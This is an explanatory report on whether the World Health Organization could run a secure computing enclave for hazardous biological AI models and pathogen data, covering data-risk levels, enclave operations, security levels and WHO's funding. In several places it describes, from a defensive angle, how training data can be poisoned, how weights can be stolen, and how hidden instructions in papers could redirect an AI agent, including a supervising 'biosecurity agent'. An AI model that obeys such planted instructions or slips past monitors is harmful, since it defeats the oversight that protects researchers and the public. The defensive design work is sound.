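# Could the World Health Organization run a secure computing enclave for biological AI? Its financing, the United States withdrawal and its technical capacity

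## WHO, biological AI and the idea of a secure enclave

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the United Nations agency for health. A secure enclave is a computing environment where approved researchers use sensitive data or AI models without taking copies out. Many papers call it a "trusted research environment". Health researchers have used such environments for years, mostly to study patient records. Biosecurity researchers now want to use them for the small share of pathogen data, and the few AI models, that could help someone design a dangerous virus. An enclave that served scientists in many countries would need a host, and WHO is one candidate.

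### Biological AI models and dual use

A biological AI model learns from biological data, such as genetic or protein sequences, in roughly the way a chatbot's model learns from text. Researchers use it to predict the shape of a protein, estimate what a mutation will do, or generate sequences that do not exist in nature. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes two examples. During the Covid-19 pandemic, such models helped virologists predict which variants would escape immunity. More recently, scientists used two Evo models, which learn from DNA, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and 16 of the resulting phages worked in the laboratory.

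A model that designs an antibody to bind to a flu virus could also help a user make a virus bind more tightly to its host's cells, as *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* points out. Policymakers call such tools dual-use. United States policy has a narrower label, "dual-use research of concern", for life-science work that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) extend this concept to AI in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*.

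Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sort pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels and would leave the vast majority of biological data at the lowest level, with no restrictions. They are mainly concerned about new data that link a virus's genetic sequence to its behaviour, such as how easily it spreads between people. There is some evidence that the choice of training data matters. The developers of two large models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left viral data out of the training sets, and the models did noticeably worse on tasks about viruses. Some of the same researchers then retrained Evo 2 on sequences from viruses that infect humans, and it became better at spotting variants that evade immunity. Chan and colleagues call the recovered ability modest. Still, leaving data out gives little protection if anyone can obtain the data and retrain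 the model on them.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) explains that this person can then run it unobserved, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and that the developer cannot recall it. Developers can train a chatbot to refuse certain requests, but a model that takes in only DNA sequences cannot detect the user's intent and so has no basis for refusing. Most of the protection therefore has to come from controlling access.

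An enclave can only protect data and models that their owners have not yet published, and many models are already public. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. Its analysts examined 57 of the most advanced tools and classed some as potentially dangerous. Of these, 61.5 per cent were fully open source.

The extent of this danger is unsettled. According to the same review, no published study shows AI designing a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory. Bloomfield and colleagues describe their own levels as hypotheses that need testing, and they note that some models predict how well a virus will thrive from its sequence alone, without laboratory measurements. If this holds widely, restricting access to the measurements would improve safety less than they hope, because so many viral sequences are already public.

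### One visit to an enclave

A virologist in Nairobi, for example, might use an enclave to find out whether a model can predict which variants of a virus will make an existing vaccine less effective. She needs the kind of data that biosecurity researchers would keep off the open web.

She first submits an application. Staff check her identity document and publications, read her grant papers, and telephone a colleague at her institute who knows the project. Carter and Butchello suggest these checks, among others, for the riskiest tools. Her institute signs an agreement that binds her to the stated project, and she completes a short course on preventing misuse.

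She then logs in with a password and a second proof of identity and gets a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated on the host's servers and sealed off from the internet. She cannot download the data. She submits her analysis code, which runs where the data are, and the system records every job.

At the end she asks to take away the model she has retrained and a table showing how often the predictions were right. A human checker reviews both, a step known as output checking. The checker releases the table, which she publishes, but the model has to stay in the enclave because its weights may contain much of what the enclave exists to protect. Bloomfield and colleagues would bar the export of weights from any model trained on high-hazard material.

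Several health enclaves already work this way, including OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States. Bloomfield and colleagues take them as evidence that the approach works at scale, but concede that this experience does not extend to training large AI models.

Three separate jobs lie behind that visit. Somebody set the rules: which data count as hazardous, which purposes are acceptable, what may leave. Somebody decided who gets in, by applying those rules to one virologist and her institute. And somebody ran the machines, which means the servers, the security and the logs, day and night. The body that does this last job is the operator. (Output checking falls awkwardly between the second job and the third, since the checker works inside the system but needs a biologist's judgement.)

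One organisation could do all three jobs, but most proposals divide them. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that an independent board write the rules, institutional or regional committees review how scientists classify their data, and a separately funded public or private body build the platform. *Know your scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) would give much of the second job to universities and other research institutions, which would vouch for their own staff as banks vet their customers. The division matters for WHO because the jobs require very different skills. A committee of experts that meets a few times a year can set rules, but responding to break-ins requires staff who are available at any hour.

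### What WHO is and how it usually works

All of WHO's member states sit in its governing body, the World Health Assembly, which meets every year, sets policy and adopts a two-year budget. An Executive Board of 34 health specialists, each designated by a member state, prepares the Assembly's decisions and follows up on them. The Secretariat, WHO's staff under Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, works from headquarters in Geneva, six regional offices and smaller country offices. A plan for an enclave would probably begin as a Secretariat paper and, if it needed new money or authority, go through the Board to the Assembly.

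WHO's constitution charges it with directing and coordinating international health work. In practice it writes standards, advises governments and brings national institutions together, and it seldom owns the technical facilities it relies on. For example, WHO has coordinated a worldwide system of flu laboratories for decades, but national institutes own the laboratories. WHO does, however, run databases and other information systems of its own.

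WHO's work on dual-use research follows the same pattern. In 2022 it issued the *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences*, which gives governments and laboratories principles and tools for managing biological risk. A group of 20 outside experts advises WHO on the subject, and the page for WHO's *Technical Advisory Group on the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences* lists artificial intelligence among the group's many fields of expertise. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) offers institutions training courses, checklists and a six-step method, but does not mention AI. AI did come up in September 2025, when WHO brought scientific publishers together to compare how they handle risky manuscripts, according to WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*. All of this belongs to the first job, and governments, institutions and journals still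 make the decisions about particular scientists, papers or datasets.

### Why an international host, and why WHO

A single country could build an enclave for its own scientists, and that may well happen first. The case for an international enclave starts with how easily data cross borders. Bloomfield and colleagues write for the United States, but they think their scheme will last only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules, since otherwise the work can move to wherever the rules are loosest. On its own, this argument supports common rules rather than a shared enclave, because twenty national enclaves could all follow the same rules.

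Fair access is a better argument for a common host. People interviewed by Carter and Butchello warned that checks on a user's legitimacy tend to favour well-known, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. The virologist in Nairobi might pass every check at an international enclave but still wait behind domestic applicants at a foreign one, or lose access to it if relations between the two governments worsen. *Without Global Governance, AI-Enabled Biodesign Tools Risk Dangerous Proliferation*, a position paper, goes beyond common rules by proposing an international registry that classifies models by risk, access to the most capable systems for vetted users, and a reserve to keep access fair during health emergencies.

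Any United Nations host would have the drawback of being slow. *AI Bio Global Forum Structure and Goals* (2024), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group in Washington, compares existing bodies as models for an international forum on AI and biology. It notes that the UN's civil aviation agency takes more than two years to develop technical standards, but lists its representation of states as a strength. In the two years 2023 and 2024, developers of biological AI released almost as many tools as in the previous four.

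WHO comes to mind because its mandate is health, its membership is close to universal (although the United States announced its departure in January 2025), and its member states are already negotiating who may have pathogen data and on what terms. In May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement but left an essential annex, on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS), to be written later. Under PABS, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that might cause a pandemic, and get a fair share of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments in return. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), the negotiators now aim to have the annex ready for the Assembly of May 2027.

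An enclave fits awkwardly with PABS, which is meant to share sequences quickly, because an enclave keeps its contents from leaving. Bloomfield and colleagues recognise this and would lift their restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. A host with WHO's emergency duties would have to lift them quickly, under pressure both to release the data and to withhold it.

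### Who has proposed a role for WHO

A brief search of the web and the research literature found no published proposal for WHO to run a secure enclave for biological AI, and no WHO response to such an idea. Government papers or conference documents may contain one.

The closest thing to a proposal for a WHO enclave is a letter that scientists and civil society organisations sent to WHO's member states on 10 February 2026, with the PABS talks in mind. Third World Network, an advocacy group that signed it, published the full text in *Scientists Warn of Critical Biosecurity Gaps in Pandemic Agreement* (2026). The signatories argue that AI and synthetic biology have made anonymous access to pathogen sequences too dangerous. They want every recipient of samples or sequences to be identified and bound by contract, and they want scientists to report to WHO any research that makes a pathogen more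 harmful or more likely to cause a pandemic. The laboratories and databases that hold the material would have to be "accountable to WHO Member States" and keep transparent logs of access and use.

That would give WHO and its members strong influence over the rules and some influence over who gets access. The letter leaves the computers with the databases' current operators and does not discuss hosting AI models.

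WHO's members have not even agreed that people who download pathogen sequences should give their names. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that at the July 2026 talks, developed countries were pressing for anonymous access to sequences, while developing countries feared that without identified users they would hand over data and get no vaccines in return. The dispute is mostly about who benefits, with biosecurity a secondary theme, but no enclave can work with anonymous users. Until members agree on names, they are a long way from agreeing on identity checks and supervised computing.

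The same talks may give WHO a smaller role. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports for Third World Network, in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, that in September 2026 the negotiators asked the Secretariat for discussion papers on a WHO Coordinated Laboratory Network and on "possible WHO PABS-recognized sequence databases". Recognising a database means vouching for one that somebody else runs, so if the idea survives, WHO could end up setting conditions for outside operators of pathogen databases. That would be much closer to governing an enclave than anything in its present dual-use guidance.

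Other proposals for governing biological AI rely mainly on national governments. Organisations from China, India, Russia, the United States and elsewhere endorsed INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), which call for national policies, national contact points and a stronger Biological Weapons Convention. The recommendations also urge governments to look into international institutions, but they name none for the purpose and cite WHO only for two definitions. NTI's *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks* asks countries that invest in AI to set up national institutes for AI safety and biosecurity.

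Another international body, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), has started developing an AI platform called the Pandemic Preparedness Engine. CEPI is a foundation that finances vaccine research with public and private money. In *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, Carter and Olsen describe tiered access, with stricter checks on users who want the riskier data and tools. Technical development is only beginning, and the platform is meant for vaccine work, so it could not readily replace a general enclave. WHO's involvement so far has been a workshop on this platform and other AI tools for pandemics, which its Regional Office for Africa hosted with CEPI in Nairobi in March 2026. Participants wanted decisions about trusted users to be made under governance that is "representative, transparent, and trusted". WHO can fairly claim to be representative,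 whether or not it owns any servers.

If someone put the question to WHO, it could well go to the advisory group on dual-use research. The group can already advise, at WHO's request, on a mechanism for reporting biological risks. One of its members, Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, is also a co-author of the paper by Pannu and colleagues on dangerous capabilities in biological AI. WHO therefore has access to people who know the subject well enough to help write an enclave's rules. However, the group's terms of reference do not include approving users or running computers.

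## What the host would have to run, and how secure it must be

A host's duties depend on what it agrees to hold. It needs little more than a website to share ordinary genome sequences. If it holds a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus more dangerous, it needs vetted staff, locked rooms and people monitoring the logs day and night.

### The five data levels

Bloomfield and colleagues sort pathogen data into Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) by what an AI model could learn from them. Each level in the table keeps the controls of the row above it and adds more. BDLs are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

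| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Condition of access | Technical controls added |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | None | Monitoring, if the holder wants it |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | Managed access | Access logs, alerts for unusual behaviour, limits on volume, risk scoring, a record of the user's intent |
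| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals cross between species, survive outdoors or escape diagnosis | Accredited identity | Hardware keys, alerts that work across institutions, watermarks |
| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of the particular use | An enclave, confidential computing, behavioural biometrics, decoy data, risk scoring in real time |
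| BDL-4 | Which changes make potential pandemic viruses spread faster, do more harm or evade immunity better than known natural strains | Pre-screening | An enclave with provenance records, facial recognition, federated learning |

An enclave is required from BDL-3 upward. At BDL-1 and BDL-2, an approved user can download a copy of the data, and the controls mainly trace that copy and detect unusual behaviour. The virologist in Nairobi needs an enclave because her data show how variants of a human virus evade immunity.

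A hardware key is a small device that users need to log in, and a watermark is a hidden marker that helps investigators trace a leaked file. Confidential computing uses special processors to hide data even from the operator's own administrators. Behavioural biometrics recognise people by how they type and move the cursor. Federated learning here means training software to spot misuse on records from several institutions without pooling the records.

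Bloomfield and colleagues admit that several of the BDL-3 controls are not ready for routine use. Few academic researchers have access to the hardware for confidential computing, and hiding sensitive data throughout a research project may be impossible. Behavioural biometrics require months of records on each user. The host should first show that it can do the older, better-understood work of an enclave and add the newer controls as they mature, rather than promise all the BDL-3 controls on its opening day.

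### The daily work of an enclave

Scientists would classify their data before collecting any, but the host would still have to confirm that each file matches its label and that nobody has tampered with it, since small changes can do damage. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment on medical language models in which replacing just 0.001 per cent of the training text with misinformation led to more harmful answers but had no consistent effect on standard test scores.

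The host would have to reclassify data whenever it combines datasets. In the policy memo *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) warns that records that pose little risk individually can together reveal a pathogen's characteristics, and that pooling them gives attackers a single target. Judd proposes a federated system for the United States, in which agencies keep their own data and researchers search all of it through one interface. An international host could use the same design and hold less data itself, but the system would then be only as secure as its weakest participating institution.

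Checks on users have to be strict but quick. Bloomfield and colleagues report that committees screening requests for human genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) can take months, and that scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary. They want guaranteed response times and an appeal to a neutral body. Judd recommends the NIH's All of Us programme, which has enrolled more than 750,000 people, as a model. Researchers who accept the terms online can see summary data, but those who want individual records must prove their affiliation, complete ethics training and sign an agreement.

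Approved users work on isolated virtual machines with access to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. The operator has to keep projects separate even when they share chips, and decide how much its own staff can see. *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026) describes an arrangement at the Swiss national supercomputing centre, CSCS, for sensitive material such as patient records. The centre supplies machines and encrypted storage, and only the institution that owns the data holds the keys. This would suit a host that did not fully trust its contractor. However, the operator could not screen the work for biological hazards without seeing it, so the host would have to place its own monitors inside the enclave.

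Researchers constantly want new software, and any package could carry malicious code. Chan and colleagues warn that compromised packages, updates or add-ons to a model may leave a lasting backdoor (a hidden way in). The usual defence is a library of approved packages, with staff who examine each addition before users can install it. This work is tedious, and delays tempt users to look for ways around the rules.

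Output checkers in health research look mainly for details that could identify a patient. In the enclave they would also look for dangerous sequences, workable laboratory protocols and advice on improving a pathogen. But even good checkers cannot stop a user from remembering what was on the screen. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, from the American non-profit research organisation RAND, notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen is enough to give away some of AI companies' research secrets. A short list of mutations would be just as easy to leak, so the enclave also has to limit what users can see while they work.

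Monitoring is meant to catch what the earlier checks missed. Suspicious signs include a surge in activity, a login from an unexpected country, or heavy use in the week before someone leaves a job. Operators can also plant decoys, such as a record of a protein that could not fold, which an honest project would have little reason to open. False alarms are likely at first because nobody has good records of normal use. Insiders are harder to catch because they can bypass the checks and the monitoring, so someone outside the operating team should review what the administrators do.

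A user's access should end when the project ends or the user leaves their job, whichever comes first. Staff must be able to cut off a user immediately, which includes stopping their running jobs and closing their open sessions, because changing the password may not do so. If staff suspect a break-in, they should isolate the affected machines, preserve the logs, work out what left the system and tell the owners of the data.

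Each of these functions needs different people and fails in its own way:

| Function | Skills needed | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving and classifying data | Virology, data management | Two reviewers give the same file different levels |
| Checking users | Identity checks, knowledge of research institutions worldwide | Long waits, or refusals concentrated in poorer countries |
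| Isolated computing | Systems and GPU engineering | One project can see another's files |
| Software installation | Software security | Nobody can say where a package came from |
| Output checking | Statistics, machine learning, biosecurity | Checkers approve almost everything within minutes |
| Monitoring | Security analysis, day and night | Alerts sit unopened over a weekend |
| Withdrawing access | Account administration, contacts at users' institutions | Former employees can still log in |
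| Incident response | Digital forensics, law, crisis communication | Staff cannot reconstruct who did what |

### Holding data, serving a model or training one

An enclave that only holds data is the most familiar kind. Users bring code, run it on modest computers and leave with tables and charts. The health enclaves mostly do this, and the main risk is that the results expose raw data.

An enclave that serves a finished model can restrict access much more tightly. Users submit a query, such as a sequence to score, and receive a prediction, so nobody outside needs access to the weights. The remaining danger is that someone submits enough queries to train an imitation of the model, but limiting the number of queries reduces that risk.

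RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a data center for running finished AI models ("inference") securely. The design divides the system into sealed parts, connects them with one-way data links, and uses mathematical proofs to check critical components. RAND maintains that proven technology is enough to build such a center today and to protect models against the most advanced state attackers, but it is still urging others to begin detailed design and prototypes. Because users would have to accept limited connections, fixed software and little physical access, RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

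Fixed software rules out most training, because researchers change their code all the time. Training code also needs direct access to the data and the weights. Large training runs may require special computing clusters or a partnership with one of the biggest cloud companies, according to Bloomfield and colleagues. A new host would do better to start with data and finished models, and accept training only after showing it can keep weights inside the enclave.

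Model weights need the strongest protection because nobody can recall a stolen copy. Closing the thief's account does not stop the model from running elsewhere, and police who seize one copy cannot show that no others exist.

The thief also avoids most of the expense of training the model. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, cited a reported computing cost of $78 million to train the chatbot model GPT-4, and an estimated cost of half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words) to run such a model. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently. It saw some protection in the size of such models, since a thief who copies terabytes is easier to notice. A biological model that fits on a memory stick would lack that protection.

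Stolen data are just as hard to recall, but the thief still has to train a model on them. Carter and Butchello point out that a competent person with the code, the training data and enough computing power can build an equivalent model. How much protection the training step gives depends on its cost, and it may be slight for a small model.

### Which models need an enclave

Most biological models do not need a secure enclave. Carter and Butchello sort them into four risk levels. An example of level 1 is a model that predicts whether two proteins will interact. An example of level 2 is a general model trained on sequences from across the living world but not validated in the laboratory. An example of level 3 is a model that redesigns a virus used in gene therapy so that the virus escapes the patient's immunity. An example of level 4 is a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and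 validated with new experiments on what different variants do.

The requirements for access depend on this level and on how much of the model the user gets. A user who wants a full copy of a level 4 model must have a specific project that requires it. A user who only sends queries through an application programming interface (API), while the model stays on the host's machines, needs a reason but no specific project. At lower levels too, API users face the checks that would apply to a full copy of a model one level lower. At levels 3 and 4, the licence for a full copy should forbid passing it on, or the developer can provide the weights inside protected infrastructure that prevents downloads, which is effectively an enclave.

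The framework is based on six interviews about existing systems, 15 more about the framework itself, and a workshop. It therefore reflects informed opinion on what is practical, and nobody has yet tested how many bad actors the checks would stop. Companies that sell synthetic DNA are stricter, often asking for signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer when an order resembles a pathogen. An enclave could ask for the same. A host would need this scale to grade models and the BDLs to grade data.

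CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine will need several kinds of protection because its designers want AI agents to plan and carry out tasks in vaccine development. Besides tiered access, Carter and Olsen describe plans for keeping data in separate places, risk assessments and guardrails for the data and models, and an autonomous "biosecurity agent" that would oversee the system and flag risks. RAND is helping CEPI work out how someone might misuse the engine. The access system is also meant to protect patient records, trade secrets and data under international sharing agreements, all of which a WHO enclave would probably receive.

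Carter and Olsen acknowledge that there are no off-the-shelf solutions or established best practices for any of this, and they expect the details to change. The biosecurity agent is the least certain part. Chan and colleagues warn that instructions hidden in a research paper or database can redirect an AI agent, so text that misleads the working agents might also mislead the biosecurity agent supervising them. People would still have to review what it flags and test for what it misses.

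### Which attackers to plan for

Some leaks come from careless users rather than attackers, such as when someone photographs a screen for a colleague or lends out a login. Short training courses, hardware keys and a ban on downloads prevent much of this, and any competent host can provide them.

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels (SLs) for protection against deliberate theft, each matched to a class of attacker. SL1 should hold against amateurs, and SL2 against professional criminals looking for an easy target. SL3 should hold against organised crime and insiders, and SL4 against the ordinary operations of leading state agencies. SL5 should hold against those agencies' top-priority operations, which RAND compares to the work of 1,000 specialists whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge.

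RAND based these levels on interviews with 32 experts and a list of 38 ways to steal weights, most of which attackers have already used somewhere. The experts agreed much more about weaker attackers than about state attackers. They also generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk.

RAND does not tell model owners which security level to choose, but SL3 is a reasonable minimum for BDL-3 data because RAND's third class of attackers includes terrorists and disgruntled employees. Such people may also have more to gain than a state, since Chan and colleagues expect well-equipped states, which can already do so much, to get less relative benefit from AI.

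SL3 may not be enough for long. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay from an American think tank, predicts that AI will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. BDL-4 data, and any model trained on them, therefore need SL4. A model would need SL5 if its theft by even one determined state would be a disaster, and a host that could not provide SL5 should refuse the model.

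An international host might also be attacked by its own members. RAND's list of attack methods includes bribery, extortion, pressure on the organisation and getting a chosen candidate hired. RAND also warns that protecting weights is much harder in a country whose intelligence services target organisations on their own soil. The choice of country and the vetting of staff would therefore matter as much as the software, and member states might find both awkward to discuss.

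Since 2024, most new work has concerned the top level, Security Level 5 (SL5). *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a project with more than 50 participants to write a standard that covers computers, buildings, insiders and suppliers. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026. It defines SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" the most capable attackers, which falls well short of a guarantee.

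In its work on research secrets, RAND found that the measures for the lower security levels closely follow industry best practice, which many leading AI developers may already apply. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* suggests starting with the strictest general set of controls from the US standards agency NIST and recording where AI hardware needs more. A host could start with those controls without waiting for an SL5 standard.

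### Slower research and public data

An enclave slows research, and in an outbreak the delay could lead to deaths. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, applies the BDLs to research from early 2020. Scientists released the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories were studying how the virus binds to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine designs before WHO declared a pandemic in March. Much of that research might have counted as BDL-3 or BDL-4.

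Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions during a significant outbreak, but in January 2020 nobody knew how significant the COVID-19 outbreak would be. A panel would have had to decide with very little information, possibly before its first meeting. The host can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on a trigger that ends restrictions on a newly spreading virus unless the panel acts to keep them. The trigger should cover only that virus, because the host cannot take back what it releases.

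Academic promotion incentives are another obstacle. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), from the same blog and written by an academic who sits on promotion committees, reports that these committees reward open code and open weights, and that most would give little credit for a controlled release. Laboratories would also have to pay to keep a controlled service running for years. A shared enclave would take over the hosting, but it would not change what the committees reward.

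Critics can also object that an enclave would restrict access to what anyone can already download. The objection is largely right for existing sequences, because moving copies into an enclave would inconvenience honest users without stopping anyone else.

Bloomfield and colleagues reply that their rules apply only to newly created data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) gives the main reason to act before publication, which is that nobody can recall hazardous data once they are on the open web. New data are also likely to stay valuable, since the National Academies expect biological AI to keep depending on large datasets (*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, 2025). The reply is convincing for new experiments that link mutations to how a virus behaves. It is weaker for sequences alone, and Chan and colleagues still consider it an open question how much an openly released model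 adds to what an attacker could find anyway. A host should therefore admit material only if it can explain what the restriction would prevent.

### Ten tests for a host

In a study of how the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors enforce security standards, RAND found that they need capable institutions, clear requirements, outside verification and a means of enforcement. A written policy is therefore not enough to pass the tests below. WHO, or whoever runs the machines for it, would have to show each of these things in practice:

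1. Staff can give the level of every dataset and model in the enclave, say who assigned it, and explain why public copies do not make the restriction pointless.
2. They verify each user's identity, institution and project, decide by a published deadline, and offer an appeal to someone independent.
3. Outside testers with an ordinary user's account cannot download raw data, reach the internet or see another project.
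4. The enclave has enough GPUs for the work it accepts, and it turns away training projects until it can keep the finished weights inside.
5. Staff can trace every software package to a source they have approved.
6. Output checkers catch dangerous results that testers have hidden among harmless ones.
7. Someone on duty at three in the morning notices a simulated theft, including one by an administrator.
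8. Staff can cut off any user within minutes and stop that person's running jobs.
9. In the past year they have rehearsed both a break-in and the emergency release of data in an outbreak.
10. An independent assessor has confirmed SL3 for BDL-3 data, and SL4 for BDL-4 data and models trained on them, and has the power to close the enclave if it falls short.

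## How WHO is funded, and what earmarking does to a permanent service

An enclave would have to keep passing those ten tests for years after it opened. That requires steady income, but most of WHO's income is grants for particular projects, which donors can decline to renew.

### Where the money comes from

WHO's income comes mainly from assessed and voluntary contributions. Assessed contributions are compulsory fees that 196 members and associate members owe every year. According to WHO's *Assessed contributions*, the United Nations calculates each country's share, mainly from its GDP, and the World Health Assembly approves the scale every two years. Voluntary contributions are extra money that governments, foundations and others choose to give.

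WHO's internal manual divides voluntary contributions into three kinds, according to how strictly donors restrict their use. Core voluntary contributions are fully flexible. Thematic contributions are lightly earmarked, and managers can spend them on salaries or activities as they see fit. Specified contributions pay for a detailed project on terms agreed between the donor and WHO. Most of the money WHO raises is specified. The development news site Devex calculated that earmarked contributions made up 78.1 per cent of WHO's revenue from 2014 to 2023, against 15.7 per cent from fees.

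WHO also charges overhead on each voluntary contribution to pay for leadership, management and administration. It calls this money "programme support costs" and groups it with fees and core voluntary contributions as "flexible funds". But overhead income rises and falls with project grants, so when donors cut them, WHO also loses money for administrators who serve the whole organization.

WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025) gives the mix for the base budget, which pays for WHO's core work:

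| Kind of money | Who decides how to spend it | Share of base funding, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions | The Director-General, after consulting senior leaders | 19% |
| Overhead on voluntary grants | The same | 14% |
| Core voluntary contributions | The same | 9% |
| Thematic and specified contributions | A committee of senior managers (thematic) or a project manager bound by the donor's terms (specified) | 58% |

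The base budget was $4.97 billion of the $6.83 billion total in that biennium. Polio eradication, emergency operations and a few special programmes with their own governing arrangements made up the rest. The Director-General can raise the emergency budget as crises occur, and by March 2025 it had grown from an estimated $1 billion to $2.76 billion. An enclave would belong in the base budget, because an emergency appeal might pay for extra staff during an outbreak but could hardly pay for routine log monitoring between emergencies.

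A WHO budget authorizes spending but does not provide the money. Managers cannot plan work beyond the budgeted amount, even if a donor offers more, and they cannot spend any part of the budget that has not been funded. "We can only implement the budget if we have the financing," WHO's budget director, Imre Hollo, said in May 2025, as reported in *Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase as US Exit Squeezes Budget* (Anderson, 2025). An enclave would need both a place in the budget and funding.

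### Two dollars, from pledge to spending

Once the Assembly has adopted the budget and the scale of fees, a member state such as Norway owes its annual fee even if it disagrees with parts of the budget. WHO treats fees as available from the start of the biennium, so managers can plan around them before the cash arrives. By then the Director-General has set an allotment for headquarters and each region. In 2024–2025 about two-thirds of flexible money went to regional and country offices.

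A dollar of Norway's fee probably goes toward a salary. By March 2025 WHO had spent $1,038 million of the biennium's flexible money on staff and contractual services. If the work is still needed the following year, Norway's next fee can pay for it again. The weakness of this arrangement is that a member may not pay, which leaves WHO short of money for a plan it has already begun to carry out.

A foundation that funds a biosecurity enclave at WHO does so voluntarily. Before it gives the money, its staff and a WHO manager have to agree on a detailed project and the conditions of the grant. WHO takes its overhead, and the manager spends the rest on what the agreement lists, perhaps servers, a software licence and two engineers on short contracts. If a serious flaw turns up elsewhere in WHO's network, the manager cannot use the grant to repair it without the donor's consent, even if the flaw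 endangers the enclave.

When the project ends, WHO still has the servers but no longer has the money to pay the engineers. A donor can also end an agreement early, as the United States did with several in 2025. Even when donors honour their agreements, voluntary contributions sometimes arrive so late in the biennium that a programme looks fully funded in the final accounts, although its staff could not do much of the planned work.

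### From fees to grants, and part of the way back

WHO was at first funded only by membership fees. Premium Times' *WHO says finances stabilised after restructuring, funding shocks* reports that Tedros told the Assembly in May 2026 that fees had fallen to 20 per cent of the base budget by 2017. Health Policy Watch's *WHO Needs to Explore Incentives for Flexible Donations* describes research by Obichukwu Iwunna, Jonathan Kennedy and Andrew Harmer, who point to the zero-growth policies of the 1980s and 1990s, which held fees at about their mid-1990s level. WHO figures show that voluntary contributions rose from 75 to 88 per cent of the total between 2010 and 2021.

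Fees covered only 16 per cent of the approved programme budget for 2020–2021, according to WHO (2025). In May 2022, members agreed to raise them gradually to half of the base budget by 2030–2031 at the latest. They approved the first increase, of 20 per cent, in May 2023 for the 2024–2025 budget, according to *Member States approve 20% increase in assessed contributions for WHO* (2023) from the Pan American Health Organization, which also serves as WHO's office for the Americas. In May 2025, they approved a second 20 per cent increase for 2026–2027.

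BusinessDay puts the second increase at $90 million a year. WHO originally proposed $229.6 million over two years, or about $115 million a year, according to Devex's *WHO pleads for 20% funding increase as some countries push back*. The United States' share probably explains the difference, since the two amounts are close.

Estimates of the share of WHO's budget that fees now cover range from about 20 to 40 per cent. Anderson reports that they cover 40 per cent of the 2026–2027 base budget of $4.2 billion. Budi Gunadi Sadikin, Indonesia's health minister and a candidate to succeed Tedros, said 20 or 30 per cent in an AFP interview that Boursorama (2026) published in November. He was talking about the total budget, which is $6.2 billion including emergencies and polio. Forty per cent of the base budget is 27 per cent of that total, so the two statements are compatible.

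The dollar amounts, however, suggest that 40 per cent is too high. Health Policy Watch's *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today* reported WHO data showing that, with the second increase, fees would bring in $537 million in 2026 without the United States and $693 million with it. Doubling these amounts to cover the biennium gives the following shares:

| Budget for 2026–2027 | Fees without the United States ($1.07 billion) | Fees with the United States ($1.39 billion) |
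|---|---|---|
| Base budget proposed in January 2025, $4.9 billion | 22% | 28% |
| Base budget as adopted, $4.2 billion | 26% | 33% |
| Total with emergencies and polio, $6.2 billion | 17% | 22% |

Anyone planning an enclave should assume that fees cover about a quarter of the base budget. That share rose from 22 to 26 per cent without any new money, because the base budget shrank.

### Pockets of poverty

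At the end of March 2025 WHO had, or expected to get, 96 per cent of the money for its 2024–2025 base budget. That sounds as if nearly every programme could pay its way, but the breakdown by office and goal is very uneven. Headquarters had 172 per cent of its budget for improving access to essential health services. The regional office for Africa had 17 per cent of its budget for protecting people from financial hardship caused by health costs. Across all offices, the work of preparing countries for health emergencies had half of what it needed. (These figures leave out about $340 million that WHO had not yet distributed, which would have improved them slightly.)

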